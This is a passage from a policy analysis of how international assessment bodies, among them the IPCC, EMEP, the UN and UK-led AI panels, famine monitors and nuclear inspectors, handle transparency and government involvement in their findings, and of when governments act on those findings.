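The objection about deaths was harder to answer. Gaza Governorate had roughly 900,000 people, so the threshold was about 180 deaths a day. Gaza's health ministry had recorded fewer than 300 deaths from malnutrition during the entire war. But its figure left out many deaths at home and deaths from infections that hunger had made worse, and the war had badly damaged its record-keeping. The committee had inferred from the other evidence that deaths had probably passed the threshold. There was no representative survey of recent deaths to confirm this, and the fighting and Israel's control of access made it very difficult to conduct one.

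Publishing the thresholds did not persuade Israel, but it let other governments answer one of the two questions by reading a manual, while the other needed better data. In December 2025, after a ceasefire had allowed more food in, the IPC reported that no part of Gaza was still in famine. Israel's foreign ministry presented this as an admission that there was no famine, which shows that it was willing to use an IPC finding that suited it.

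### When openness backfires

Publishing a test can help people pass it without doing what it is meant to measure. The official laboratory test for car emissions used a known pattern of speeds, and Volkswagen wrote software that recognised the pattern and fully turned on the pollution controls only during the test. In 2015, American regulators announced that some of Volkswagen's diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Leaked questions create a similar problem in tests of AI systems.

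A body can reduce this problem by publishing its rules but keeping the particular test secret, as nuclear inspectors do when they choose items at random. *From Particles to Policy* (Yahav, Spector and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of this for solar geoengineering, in which governments would cool the planet by releasing reflective particles high in the atmosphere. Each batch would contain a public chemical marker that anyone could trace by sampling the air. It would also contain a hidden marker, known only to the coordinating authority and accredited laboratories, which would expose anyone who had copied the public one. However, outsiders would have to trust the authority about the hidden marker. Most of the team behind the paper also works for Stardust, a company developing such particles.

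A country would be taking a risk if it relied on the CTBTO's published limit of about 500 tonnes to judge how large a test it could hide at a known test site. Analysts can compare new signals from such a site with records of old explosions there. Liang cites an estimate by two experts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that the network might detect blasts of only a few tonnes at these sites.

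Secret evidence is a harder problem, because a government that publishes it may lose the source. The Loop's *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* argues that governments making public accusations should provide evidence and accept independent scrutiny. One compromise is to show the evidence to outside experts who publish only their opinion of it, as the CIA's panel did in 1997. For an accusation against a rival, the experts would probably have to come from several countries, and the accuser might not trust all of them with its secrets.

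When a measurement body admits doubt, opponents can quote the admission against it. Israel focused on the famine threshold with the weakest data, and critics of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used one error in a 2007 report to attack all of the panel's work. But admitting doubt may reduce trust less than officials fear. In experiments published in 2020, psychologists at Cambridge found that people trusted a figure only slightly less when it came with a numerical range, while vague verbal warnings reduced trust more. The participants were members of the public with little at stake, so governments in a dispute may react differently.

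Omitting uncertainty can also cause problems. On 6 February, Floyd gave the network's 500-tonne limit but also said that more detailed analysis had not changed the determination. If he had added that smaller events might be in the raw records without appearing in the bulletin, his statement eleven days later would have looked more like an update than a reversal.

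## Should governments take part in writing the findings?

When a measurement body publishes its work, governments can check its judgement after it has reached a conclusion. Some bodies involve governments earlier, by letting them comment on a draft or even approve its wording.

Governments that take part in writing the findings can correct mistakes about their own countries, and they find it harder to disown the result later. But they can also remove whatever embarrasses them. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the United Nations for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the success of the UN's new AI panel depends on balancing these effects.

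Governments can choose the questions, nominate the experts, supply data, comment on drafts or approve the final text. Approving the text gives them the most opportunity to soften findings, and the climate panel, the IPCC, has let them approve text in its reports for more than three decades.

### How the climate panel approves a summary

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988, and 195 governments now belong to it. They agree on an outline for each report. Governments and observer organisations then nominate experts, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments chooses the authors.

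Other experts review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second. The authors must respond to every comment, and separate review editors check that they do. For the 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors responded to 78,007 comments. Governments then comment once more, on the draft of a short "summary for policymakers".

Finally, government delegates meet the authors, often for a week or more, to approve this summary line by line. The chair puts each sentence on a screen, and any delegation may object. Small groups negotiate over the disputed sentences, sometimes through the night. The rules allow a government to record a differing view, but delegates usually keep negotiating until nobody objects, so one determined government can often get a sentence weakened or deleted. The authors can reject wording that contradicts the chapters. Governments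 therefore have much more power to remove statements from the summary than to insert false ones.

Governments accept the long chapters as a whole and do not edit them. The authors may still adjust a chapter afterwards to make it consistent with the approved summary, and this rule has caused trouble. In 1996 Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, accused IPCC scientists of deception because Ben Santer, who led the chapter on the causes of warming, had revised it after the approval session. The IPCC's leaders replied that Santer was responding to review comments and had followed the rules. Because governments had been present, it was easier to portray his revision as political.

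### What governments change

The summary approved at that session, in Madrid in 1995, became famous for its statement that the evidence suggested a "discernible" human influence on the climate. The word in the draft was "appreciable", and delegates settled on the weaker one after objections led by Saudi Arabia.

Katharine Mach and three colleagues studied such revisions more systematically in 2016 by comparing drafts of recent summaries with the approved versions. The text grew by 17% to 53% during approval. Governments evidently add text as well as cut it, although a longer summary can also be vaguer.

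Governments made their best-known cuts to an IPCC summary in Berlin in April 2014, while approving one on how to reduce emissions. Delegates removed figures showing how fast emissions were rising in countries grouped by income. Some middle-income countries feared that rich countries would use these groupings against them in the negotiations that led to the Paris climate agreement. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that delegates had also deleted nearly three-quarters of the text summarising that chapter by removing anything that made any government uncomfortable.

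Others who wrote the same report disagreed about whether this was censorship. Navroz Dubash and two colleagues argued that governments had a legitimate interest in the choice of country groups because it had political implications from the start. This is a reasonable point about presenting data, but it does not explain why so much of the text on cooperation had to be removed. Later that year, delegates in Copenhagen dropped a box from another summary because they could not agree how to describe what would count as dangerous climate change.

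Material deleted from the summary usually remains in the chapters, which anyone can read. But ministers and journalists mostly read the summary, so the omission still matters.

Sentences that survive government approval gain credibility. In the earlier example of a body with two opposed members, a report that both supported was as good as one from an honest body. Oil exporters and low-lying island states have similarly opposed interests, and in 2021 both approved the statement that it is "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the planet. A reader who suspects either group of bending the science can take this agreement seriously. Readers learn little from a missing sentence, since a single objection may have removed it.

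But approving a report does not commit a government to very much. In October 2018 the United States joined the consensus on a report about 1.5 °C of warming, but said that accepting the report did not imply endorsing its findings. Two months later, at climate talks in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report, although all four belonged to the panel that had approved its summary.

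### A false date for the Himalayan glaciers

The IPCC's most damaging mistake was in a chapter, which governments had not edited. The 2007 report on the impacts of climate change claimed that glaciers in the Himalayas were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at the current rate, but glaciers that thick could not melt so quickly. The claim came from a 2005 report by the campaign group WWF, which relied on a 1999 magazine interview with one glaciologist.

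In November 2009 the Indian environment ministry published a paper that questioned alarming claims about Himalayan glaciers. Rajendra Pachauri, the IPCC's chair, dismissed it as "voodoo science". In January 2010 the IPCC admitted that it had poor evidence for its claim that the glaciers could disappear by 2035, and that its authors had not properly applied its procedures.

The claim was not in the summary for policymakers, so delegates never debated it line by line. But reviewers, including the Japanese government, had questioned the passage in draft. The authors did not follow up these comments properly. If they had, a government's participation could have made the report more accurate.

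In March 2010 Pachauri and the UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The review committee, chaired by the economist Harold Shapiro, reported that August. It found that the assessment process had been successful overall, but that the IPCC needed stronger management and better checks. It wanted review editors to ensure that authors dealt with serious objections, and it asked for clearer rules on sources that had not been peer reviewed. It criticised authors for expressing high confidence in statements too vague to test, and called for a conflict-of-interest policy, which the IPCC lacked.

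Over the next two years the governments adopted much of this. They created an executive committee, a procedure for correcting errors and a conflict-of-interest policy that covers authors as well as leaders. The IPCC also issued new guidance on expressing uncertainty, which defines "likely", for example, as a probability of at least 66%. Governments kept the right to approve the summary line by line.

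### The United States leaves the climate panel

On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump signed a memorandum withdrawing the United States from 66 international organisations, which he described as contrary to American interests. The list included the IPCC and the UN's main climate treaty. American officials had already stopped taking part, and missed an IPCC meeting in Hangzhou, China, in February 2025. The IPCC has no founding treaty for a country to renounce, so withdrawal mainly means that the government no longer attends or pays. American scientists can still serve as authors, because observer organisations can nominate them.

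No finding seems to have prompted the withdrawal. The administration rejected the whole purpose of international climate policy, and its right to object to any sentence gave it no reason to stay. Other governments now have one fewer objector to satisfy, but they can't tell the US government that it approved the text.

### Sulphur in Europe

European governments took a different approach to air pollution by helping to produce the data and leaving the calculations to scientists. By the 1970s, Scandinavian scientists were blaming acid lakes on sulphur from British and continental chimneys. In 1979, governments on both sides of the Cold War signed a convention on cross-border air pollution. It relied on EMEP, a monitoring programme that had begun two years earlier.

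Each country runs its own EMEP stations according to a common manual, and a Norwegian institute tests the national laboratories by sending them samples. Modelling centres in Oslo and Moscow have calculated how much of each country's pollution lands in every other country. A committee of governments oversees the work plan and budget but does not edit the results.

A protocol signed in 1984 gave the programme secure funding. Its European members must each pay a share based on the UN's scale of contributions, which largely reflects the size of their economies. A country that dislikes a result therefore cannot lawfully reduce its payment.

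The programme still depended on what governments were willing to report. The Soviet Union preferred to report the pollution crossing its western border rather than its total emissions. A 1985 protocol therefore let countries promise a 30% cut in either.

For the next sulphur agreement, negotiators used a computer model called RAINS, from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, which Eastern and Western countries had founded together. RAINS combined EMEP's figures on where pollution lands with each country's emissions and the cost of reducing them. It also used maps of "critical loads", the amount of acid that an ecosystem can absorb without lasting harm. The deposition at a given site is:

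deposition = background + (t₁ × E₁) + (t₂ × E₂) + …

Here E₁ is the first country's emissions and t₁ is the share that lands at the site. The model then calculates the cheapest set of national cuts that brings deposition down to a chosen target everywhere.

Suppose two countries each emit 100 units of sulphur. A lake receives 40% of country A's emissions and 20% of country B's, or 60 units, and the target is 50. Each unit cut costs A €3 million and B €1 million. To keep one unit out of the lake, A must spend €7.5 million (3/0.4) and B only €5 million (1/0.2). The cheapest way to meet the target is for B to cut 50 units, which costs €50 million. If both countries cut by the same percentage, it would cost about €67 million.

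The example also shows why governments care about the data. If B claimed that cutting each unit cost it €2 million, the model would calculate €10 million for each unit kept out of the lake and assign the whole cut to A. Governments supplied and checked much of the cost data and the critical-load maps, so they had opportunities to exaggerate. But a false cost estimate is easier to challenge than a request for milder wording, because it is a specific claim that another government can compare with costs at its own power stations.

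Negotiators themselves chose the target of closing at least 60% of the gap between deposition in 1990 and the critical loads, because meeting the critical loads everywhere was not feasible. The resulting protocol, signed in Oslo in 1994, gave countries different obligations. Germany promised to cut its sulphur emissions by 83% between 1980 and 2000, and Spain by 35%. Britain agreed to an 80% cut but negotiated a later deadline of 2010.

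The model evidently influenced the agreement, because the previous protocol, unlike this one, had asked every country for the same percentage cut. It is less clear how much the model changed what governments did. Some had already planned large cuts, and Britain was switching from coal to gas for its own reasons. Still, the negotiators could bargain over the targets and deadlines without asking the scientists to change their findings.

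### The International AI Safety Report

Governments have given themselves much less control over the two main international assessments of AI than over the IPCC's reports. Both synthesise research, as the IPCC does, and neither tests AI models directly.

Britain launched the *International AI Safety Report* at the AI Safety Summit it hosted in November 2023. According to the UK government's page on the report, the government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has provided the secretariat.

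Governments take part through an expert advisory panel, with one member nominated by each participating country and international organisation. The panel advises the chair, Yoshua Bengio, on the drafts but cannot veto any sentence. DSIT's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (2024), the interim edition published by Britain's technology ministry, gives the chair ultimate responsibility for the content and includes a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the governments that supported it.

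More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, published in February 2026. Over 30 countries and international organisations backed it, including Britain, China and the European Union. The United States had backed the 2025 edition but declined to back this one, as Bengio confirmed to *Time* magazine.

Because governments do not approve the text, Bengio's team can produce a new edition about once a year. But their backing also means less than it would at the IPCC, because a country gives up very little by nominating an adviser to a report it does not have to agree with. China's support shows that it considers the exercise worthwhile, but not that it accepts any particular finding.

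### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025. Its 40 members must assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI and report every year to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a conference of governments.

Governments had disagreed about their own role. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted a way for governments to guide the panel's administration, and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies. Governments could not agree on detailed rules, so they adopted a vague resolution that did not settle how the panel would set its procedures.

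More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Three UN bodies reviewed the applications, and the secretary-general, António Guterres, recommended a list of 40. No country could have more than two members.

The General Assembly would normally have approved such a list without a vote, but the United States requested one. On 12 February 2026 the list passed by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and complained that the selection had not been transparent (AP, 2026).

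Ukraine objected to the Russian member of the artificial intelligence panel, Andrei Neznamov, citing what it described as close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Britain voted in favour but urged the panel to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports and handling differences of opinion. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) records both statements.

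The panel first met on 3 March and elected two co-chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. It published its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026) on 1 July, after meeting once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The report warns that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", because by the time they have good evidence about a risk, it may be too late to act. It also finds that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable AI models themselves.

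A week later, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticised the panel in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They object first that it discloses too little. The report lists its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth) but not the amounts they gave or any conditions attached. It also contains no declarations of the members' interests, which matters because four of the 40 members, by Oweke's count, have their main job at a large American technology company. The researchers stress that they have found no evidence of capture.

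Their other main complaint is about how the report handles disagreement. The General Assembly asked the panel to document where scientists disagree as well as where they agree, but the report presents a "broad consensus" and does not set out competing views. The critics want it to explain what counts as consensus, present minority positions and state how confident it is in each claim. The report's disclaimer says only that no member "is expected to endorse" every point, though the critics quote it as admitting that no member does. The milder wording makes the problem slightly worse, since readers cannot tell whether three members doubted a finding or 15 did.

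The UN's FAQ predates the criticism but answers some of it. Members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, though the FAQ does not commit the UN to publishing the disclosures. The IPCC keeps its members' disclosures confidential, as Tucker and colleagues note, but a standing committee reviews them. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a public database, so publication is practical. The FAQ is more reassuring about interference, since it states that the UN cannot review or approve the panel's findings. The preliminary report adds that the panel had full discretion over the report's content.

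The critics also want pooled funding and more distance between the panel and its secretariat. The UN's digital technology office, which has its own policy goals, coordinates the secretariat. Oweke reports that governments had not wanted to give the office this role and had intended to draw on a wider group of UN agencies. The secretariat does include staff from some of those agencies, and staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on substance. The funding could follow the model of EMEP's compulsory contributions, but those required a treaty, which would be hard to negotiate while the United States opposes the panel's existence.

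Three months was very little time to settle disagreements among 40 people. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for its *Preliminary Report*. If that report still has no published procedures or minority views, lack of time will be a weaker excuse.

### Two proposals for more government involvement

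Before the UN panel existed, two groups of researchers had argued that governments should have a larger role. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) grew out of a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. It recommended two separate reports. The UN would produce a broad assessment over several years with deep involvement from governments, similar to the IPCC's. Independent scientists would produce a narrower report every year on the risks of advanced AI. Pouget and colleagues argued that no single process could be fast and technically rigorous while also including everyone.

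*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposes a body meant to combine speed with government approval. (Trager also worked on the Carnegie paper.) A committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government would write an annual report. A council of 40 states would approve the experts and the report. Any member state could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the text or approving the report would take a two-thirds majority.

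| Text | Who decides the final wording | Can one government block a sentence? | Can governments overrule the experts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate panel's summary | Governments, with the authors present | Usually | They can delete text but not contradict the chapters |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair | No | No |
| UN AI panel's report | The panel's 40 members | No | No |
| Oxford proposal | A council of 40 states | No, but it can add a footnote | Yes, with a two-thirds majority |

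A two-thirds rule would protect the report from isolated objections. Suppose each of the 40 states has a 2% chance of objecting to a given sentence, independently of the others. If every state had a veto, only 45% of sentences would pass (0.98⁴⁰). Under the Oxford two-thirds rule, 27 states would have to agree on the same change, which would almost never happen by chance.

But states at the UN often vote in blocs. The group of developing countries that Oweke represented has 134 of the UN's 193 members. With the same share of the council's 40 seats, it would have about 28, one more than it would need to rewrite any passage over the experts' objections. The group is too diverse to do this often, and Morse and colleagues want the leading AI countries to have seats as well. Even so, their rule would let a large majority insert a claim that the experts consider false, which delegates at the IPCC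 cannot easily do. Also requiring the experts to agree to any change would prevent this without giving any single government a veto.

The UN adopted neither design and instead created a panel led by scientists that covers a very broad range of topics every year. This is close to what Pouget and colleagues had warned against. They feared that such a panel would dilute its treatment of AI's risks and fail to win the political support that comes from involving governments. The first fear has not come true so far. Tucker and colleagues instead criticize the preliminary report for giving too much prominence to advanced AI and catastrophic risk at the expense of everyday harms.

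They suspect that this emphasis reflects the interests of the panel's most prominent members. Bengio leads or co-leads both current assessments, which helps coordinate them. But it also means that agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than agreement between reports from unconnected groups.

The second fear is harder to assess. The United States rejects any UN role in governing AI, so a right to approve the panel's text would probably not have won its support. Having that right in the IPCC did not keep the country from leaving. Approval might do more to reassure governments that accept the panel but feel that others control it.

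Some of those governments are already seeking influence in other ways. In late November 2026 Russia put a draft resolution on the panel and the Global Dialogue to a General Assembly committee. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it, and the committee approved it by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions, while Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* reports 42. Brazil, China and India supported the draft. The European Union, which had welcomed the panel's appointment in February, objected that the text departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before talks on it had begun. Mexico voted in favour but asked governments to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the dialogue.

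The draft was due to go to the full General Assembly in December. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural, so those who voted against the draft were not necessarily rejecting the panel. But although governments cannot edit the panel's reports, they can still pass resolutions about its work by majority vote, without the scientists' agreement.

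## When do governments act on a finding, and when do they reject it?

Governments have to decide what to do about a finding, however much say they had in writing it. Most of the evidence on how they decide comes from single episodes, but researchers have also studied many countries at once by tracking what governments changed and asking officials what influenced them.

### Rankings and reform

A bad ranking can give a government a reason to change its rules even when no treaty requires it to. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) tested whether the World Bank's *Doing Business* reports had this effect. A scandal over altered data later ended the reports.

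The Bank ranked every country at once, so the researchers had no unranked countries for comparison. Instead, they compared regulation in 134 countries before and after 2006, when the Bank first published a full ranking. They used four measures of how hard it was to start a business: the number of procedures, the days they took, their cost and the minimum capital required.

On all four measures, regulation eased more after the ranking appeared than before, but starting a business had already been getting easier in most countries. When the researchers allowed for this trend, they found a break in 2006 only for the cost and the number of procedures, and both results were only weakly significant. The break was a one-year drop of about 5% in cost and 2% in procedures. The researchers assumed that most of each change carries over into the next year, so these drops would eventually build up to about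 15% and 9%.

The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency that began work in 2004, used some of the Bank's figures to decide which countries received its money, so a government in those years might have cared more about the aid than about its rank.

Governments' efforts to raise their ranks are better evidence that they cared about the rankings. By 2015, more than 50 countries had committees that used the Bank's indicators to plan reforms. These countries averaged 2.7 reforms a year between 2007 and 2014, compared with 1.2 elsewhere. Each reform also moved them up about 1.03 places, compared with 0.55 elsewhere, which suggests that the committees picked reforms for their effect on the rank. However, governments that were keener on reform may have been more likely to set up a committee, and the researchers could not find out when the committees began.

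India made an especially public effort. Narendra Modi, who became prime minister in 2014, promised to raise its rank from 130th to 50th, and later to 30th. About a month after he announced the plan, his industry department published 46 proposals that closely followed the Bank's indicators. His government also ranked India's states against each other. In 2017 India rose 30 places to enter the top 100 for the first time. Rahul Gandhi, Modi's main opponent, told him to ask Indians whether doing business had become easier.

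*Doing Business* mostly measured formal rules. Doshi and colleagues cite a comparison of its figures with World Bank surveys of firms, in which the rules were largely unrelated to what firms experienced. Firms in some countries ranked poorly for construction permits got their permits faster than firms in better-ranked countries. *When Do Global Performance Assessments Influence Policy Behavior* (Parks and Masaki, 2017) describes how Afghanistan reduced the steps needed to register a business by postponing the important ones until after registration. The Bank's own evaluators called this a "paper" reform. Doshi and colleagues did not try to judge the quality of the reforms, so their results are evidence that the rankings changed rules, but not that they improved conditions for firms.

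Governments had some reason to think that investors would notice a rank. In an experiment, researchers gave 150 American investment professionals four economic facts about an unnamed country. Some were also told that it ranked 30th, others that it ranked 130th, and the rest were given no rank. On a seven-point scale, those told "130th" were about one point less willing to recommend investing than either of the other groups. A good rank had no measurable advantage over no rank. The gap between a bad rank and no rank shrank to 0.6 points once the researchers allowed for differences in the investors' backgrounds and assumptions. The investors had very little other information, so a rank probably matters less in real decisions.

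### What officials report

Parks and Masaki used a 2014 survey in which 1,788 officials from 123 low-income and middle-income countries rated, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (the maximum), how much particular assessments had influenced their government's choice of reforms. The survey covered 103 assessments, including country rankings, tests of eligibility for aid and reviews of a single country.

Officials gave higher scores to assessments in which the assessed government had taken part, by about 0.25 points for reviews of a single country and 0.43 points for assessments that compared countries. Assessments by multilateral institutions scored 0.34 to 0.39 points higher than those by non-governmental organisations, and about 0.2 points higher than those by a single government. Free online access to the assessment made little difference. *When do performance assessments influence policy behavior*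 (Masaki and Parks, 2019), the published version of the study, reaches the same main conclusion about participation and comparison.

These differences are small but fairly robust. The main ones remained when Parks and Masaki compared the same official's scores for different assessments, so generous scoring by some officials does not fully explain them. But the study counted a government as taking part even if the assessors had only consulted it before publication. The result therefore supports letting governments comment or supply data, and provides little evidence on whether to let them approve the text.

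The survey also asked officials for the main reason an assessment had been influential. The most common answer, from 20%, was that it had offered practical solutions. Another 14% said it had helped the government recognise a problem, and 13% said it fitted reforms already under way. In that last group, the government may have wanted the reforms anyway, in which case the assessment would not reach the top of the ladder of uptake. For assessments that compared countries, only 7% of officials gave advertising to investors as the main reason, although Parks and Masaki argue that governments use international comparisons for this purpose.

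A second survey casts doubt on the importance of impartiality. In *The heart of bureaucratic power*, Liese, Herold and colleagues (2021) asked ministry officials in 121 countries how far they treated each of nine international organisations, including the IMF, the World Bank and the OECD, as an expert whose recommendations deserved consideration in farm or financial policy. The best predictor of their answers was whether they thought the organisation was effectively addressing global problems. Seeing it as objective mattered much less, and seeing it as impartial did not matter at all.

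This counts against the view that governments trust a body because it is neutral. But the survey asked about policy advice, and a ministry can adopt a good idea about farm subsidies from a source it considers biased. It has more reason to care about bias when the source accuses it of breaking a treaty. The causation could also be reversed, since officials who already rely on the IMF have a reason to describe it as effective.

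Self-reports have other weaknesses. Officials who helped compile an assessment may overrate its influence, and comparing their scores for different assessments does not remove this bias. Officials may also be more willing to say that an assessment helped them than that it embarrassed them. The 2014 survey targeted people who had known about policymaking at any point between 2004 and 2013, according to the *Supplemental Information* to the working paper, so some were recalling decisions from years before. About 3,400 officials took part, but only about half knew any of the assessments well enough to rate them. In the ministry survey, 38% of those approached replied.

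### The return of a banned gas

Surveys and rankings mostly concern reforms that governments can adopt when they choose. Findings that someone has broken an international rule are a harder test of whether governments will act. One of the clearest successes concerned a gas whose production was banned.

Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, countries agreed to end nearly all production of CFC-11 by 2010. Manufacturers had used the gas mainly in refrigeration and insulating foam. Old foam still leaks it, but the amount in the air should have kept falling at a predictable rate. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that since 2012 the amount had been falling only about half as fast as before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%,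 and concluded that someone was probably producing the gas again, perhaps in eastern Asia.

That July the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 in foam. In May 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby of Bristol University located the source of much of the rise in emissions. Stations in South Korea and Japan had recorded higher concentrations of the gas when the wind came from certain parts of China. The team combined these readings with models of how air moves to estimate how much each area was emitting. They attributed an increase of about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This was around 40% to 60% of the global rise. There were too few stations elsewhere to locate the rest.

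China accepted only part of the finding. Its officials said their inspectors had found only small illegal producers, which could not explain such a large increase. But China also shut down those producers, inspected more foam factories and began to expand its own monitoring. In 2021 two further papers in *Nature* reported that annual global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes by 2019, and that eastern China accounted for roughly 60% of the drop.

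We can't be certain that the findings caused this fall, but the timing is consistent with that. Emissions had been high for about five years and began to drop soon after the first paper and the campaigners' report. They were already falling when Rigby's team published, so governments may not have needed a precise location to start acting.

China acted on the finding while disputing it. It had already banned the gas, so the government could enforce its own law against private firms without admitting that China had broken the treaty.

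### Methane alerts

Satellites can now trace some emissions to a single facility within days, but few of those responsible have acted on the information. The International Methane Emissions Observatory, part of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), looks for large plumes of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, mostly from oil and gas sites. Its analysts check the images and work out which facility is responsible, then alert the government and, where they can, the company.

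In 2024, after about two years of this work, UNEP reported that it had sent some 1,200 alerts and received a substantive response to about 1% of them. Its next report, in October 2025, gave a response rate of 12% over the previous year. By then UNEP had sent more than 3,500 alerts about sites in 33 countries.

A company that responds may only explain what happened, without fixing the leak. UNEP had confirmed about 25 cases in which someone reduced the emissions. One was in Algeria's Hassi Messaoud oil field, where satellite records showed that a leak had continued since 1999. The operator repaired it in 2024.

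The lack of any requirement to reply to satellite methane alerts may be a bigger problem than disbelief or cost. Recipients seldom claim in public that the satellites are wrong, so disbelief is probably not the main problem. Cost is not always an obstacle either, because companies can sell the gas they stop losing. More than 150 countries have joined the Global Methane Pledge, which aims to cut the world's methane emissions by 30% between 2020 and 2030. But the pledge gives no country its own target and does not mention alerts, so an official who ignores one does not break it.

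### Iraq, 2002 to 2003

Governments have more reason to attack a finding when it threatens a policy they have already prepared. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 to find out whether it still had banned weapons. Hans Blix's commission, UNMOVIC, looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA, under Mohamed ElBaradei, looked for a nuclear programme.

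Both men reported to the Security Council on 7 March 2003. ElBaradei said his inspectors had found no evidence or plausible sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. American officials had claimed that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, but the inspectors found no evidence that they were for anything but rockets. Documents describing a purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. Blix was more cautious. His inspectors had found no stocks of banned weapons, but Iraq had not accounted for some that it once had. He said finishing the work would take months. His team was clearly able to find violations, since it was supervising the destruction of missiles that exceeded the permitted range.

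On 16 March the American vice-president, Dick Cheney, said that ElBaradei was wrong and that the agency had consistently underestimated or missed what Saddam Hussein was doing. The United States and its allies invaded four days later. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, then searched the country. In 2004 it reported that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no militarily significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons. Troops did find chemical shells from before 1991.

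ElBaradei had therefore been right. Blix had not concluded whether Iraq had weapons, but the search confirmed that his inspectors had not overlooked large stocks.

Cheney's argument had some basis, because the IAEA had missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991. Suppose officials were 90% sure that Iraq had banned weapons and thought the inspectors had only a 20% chance of finding them. In 100 such cases, the inspectors would miss the weapons in 72 of the 90 cases where Iraq had them and correctly find nothing in the other 10. Iraq would therefore have weapons in 72 of the 82 cases where the inspectors found nothing, so an all-clear would lower the officials' confidence only from 90% to 88%. If the officials had put the chance of detection at 90%, an all-clear would have lowered their confidence to 47%.

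Cheney's argument was weak because inspections had changed since the 1980s. Inspectors could now go almost anywhere without notice, and no longer had to rely on Iraq's own list of sites. They also visited sites that foreign intelligence agencies had suggested. Blix later recalled that they had searched about three dozen of these and found something at only three, none of it a weapon of mass destruction. Each empty site should have reduced confidence in both the intelligence and the existence of the weapons.

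The Bush administration probably did believe that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Its troops wore heavy protective suits in the desert, and it spent large sums searching for the weapons afterwards. But its decision to invade may not have depended on the inspectors. In July 2002, before they returned to Iraq, the head of British foreign intelligence told Tony Blair that Washington now saw military action as inevitable. If he was right, even a more credible inspectorate might not have changed the American decision.

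The inspectors' findings may have influenced other governments. France, Germany and Russia all cited the inspectors, but they had opposed the Iraq war from the start. Chile and Mexico are better evidence. Both held rotating Security Council seats and declined to support a resolution authorising the war, even though they depended heavily on trade with the United States and Chile was waiting for it to sign a trade agreement. Most of their voters also opposed the war, so we cannot credit the inspectors alone.

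### Iran since June 2025

IAEA inspectors can no longer see most of what they are supposed to measure in Iran. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board declared that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement, because since 2019 it had repeatedly failed to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several undeclared sites. Nineteen of the board's 35 members voted in favour, while Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against.

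Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency stopped its verification work when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety, according to its latest report, which the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026) published in Persian.

Iranian officials accused Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, of bias. They said his report on the undeclared sites, which came out shortly before the board's vote, had given Israel a pretext. During the war, Grossi told CNN that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon, and Iran's foreign ministry replied that his statement came too late. Iran also complained that he did not condemn the attacks. Grossi did tell his board that any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the UN Charter, but he stated this as a general principle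 and did not name an attacker.

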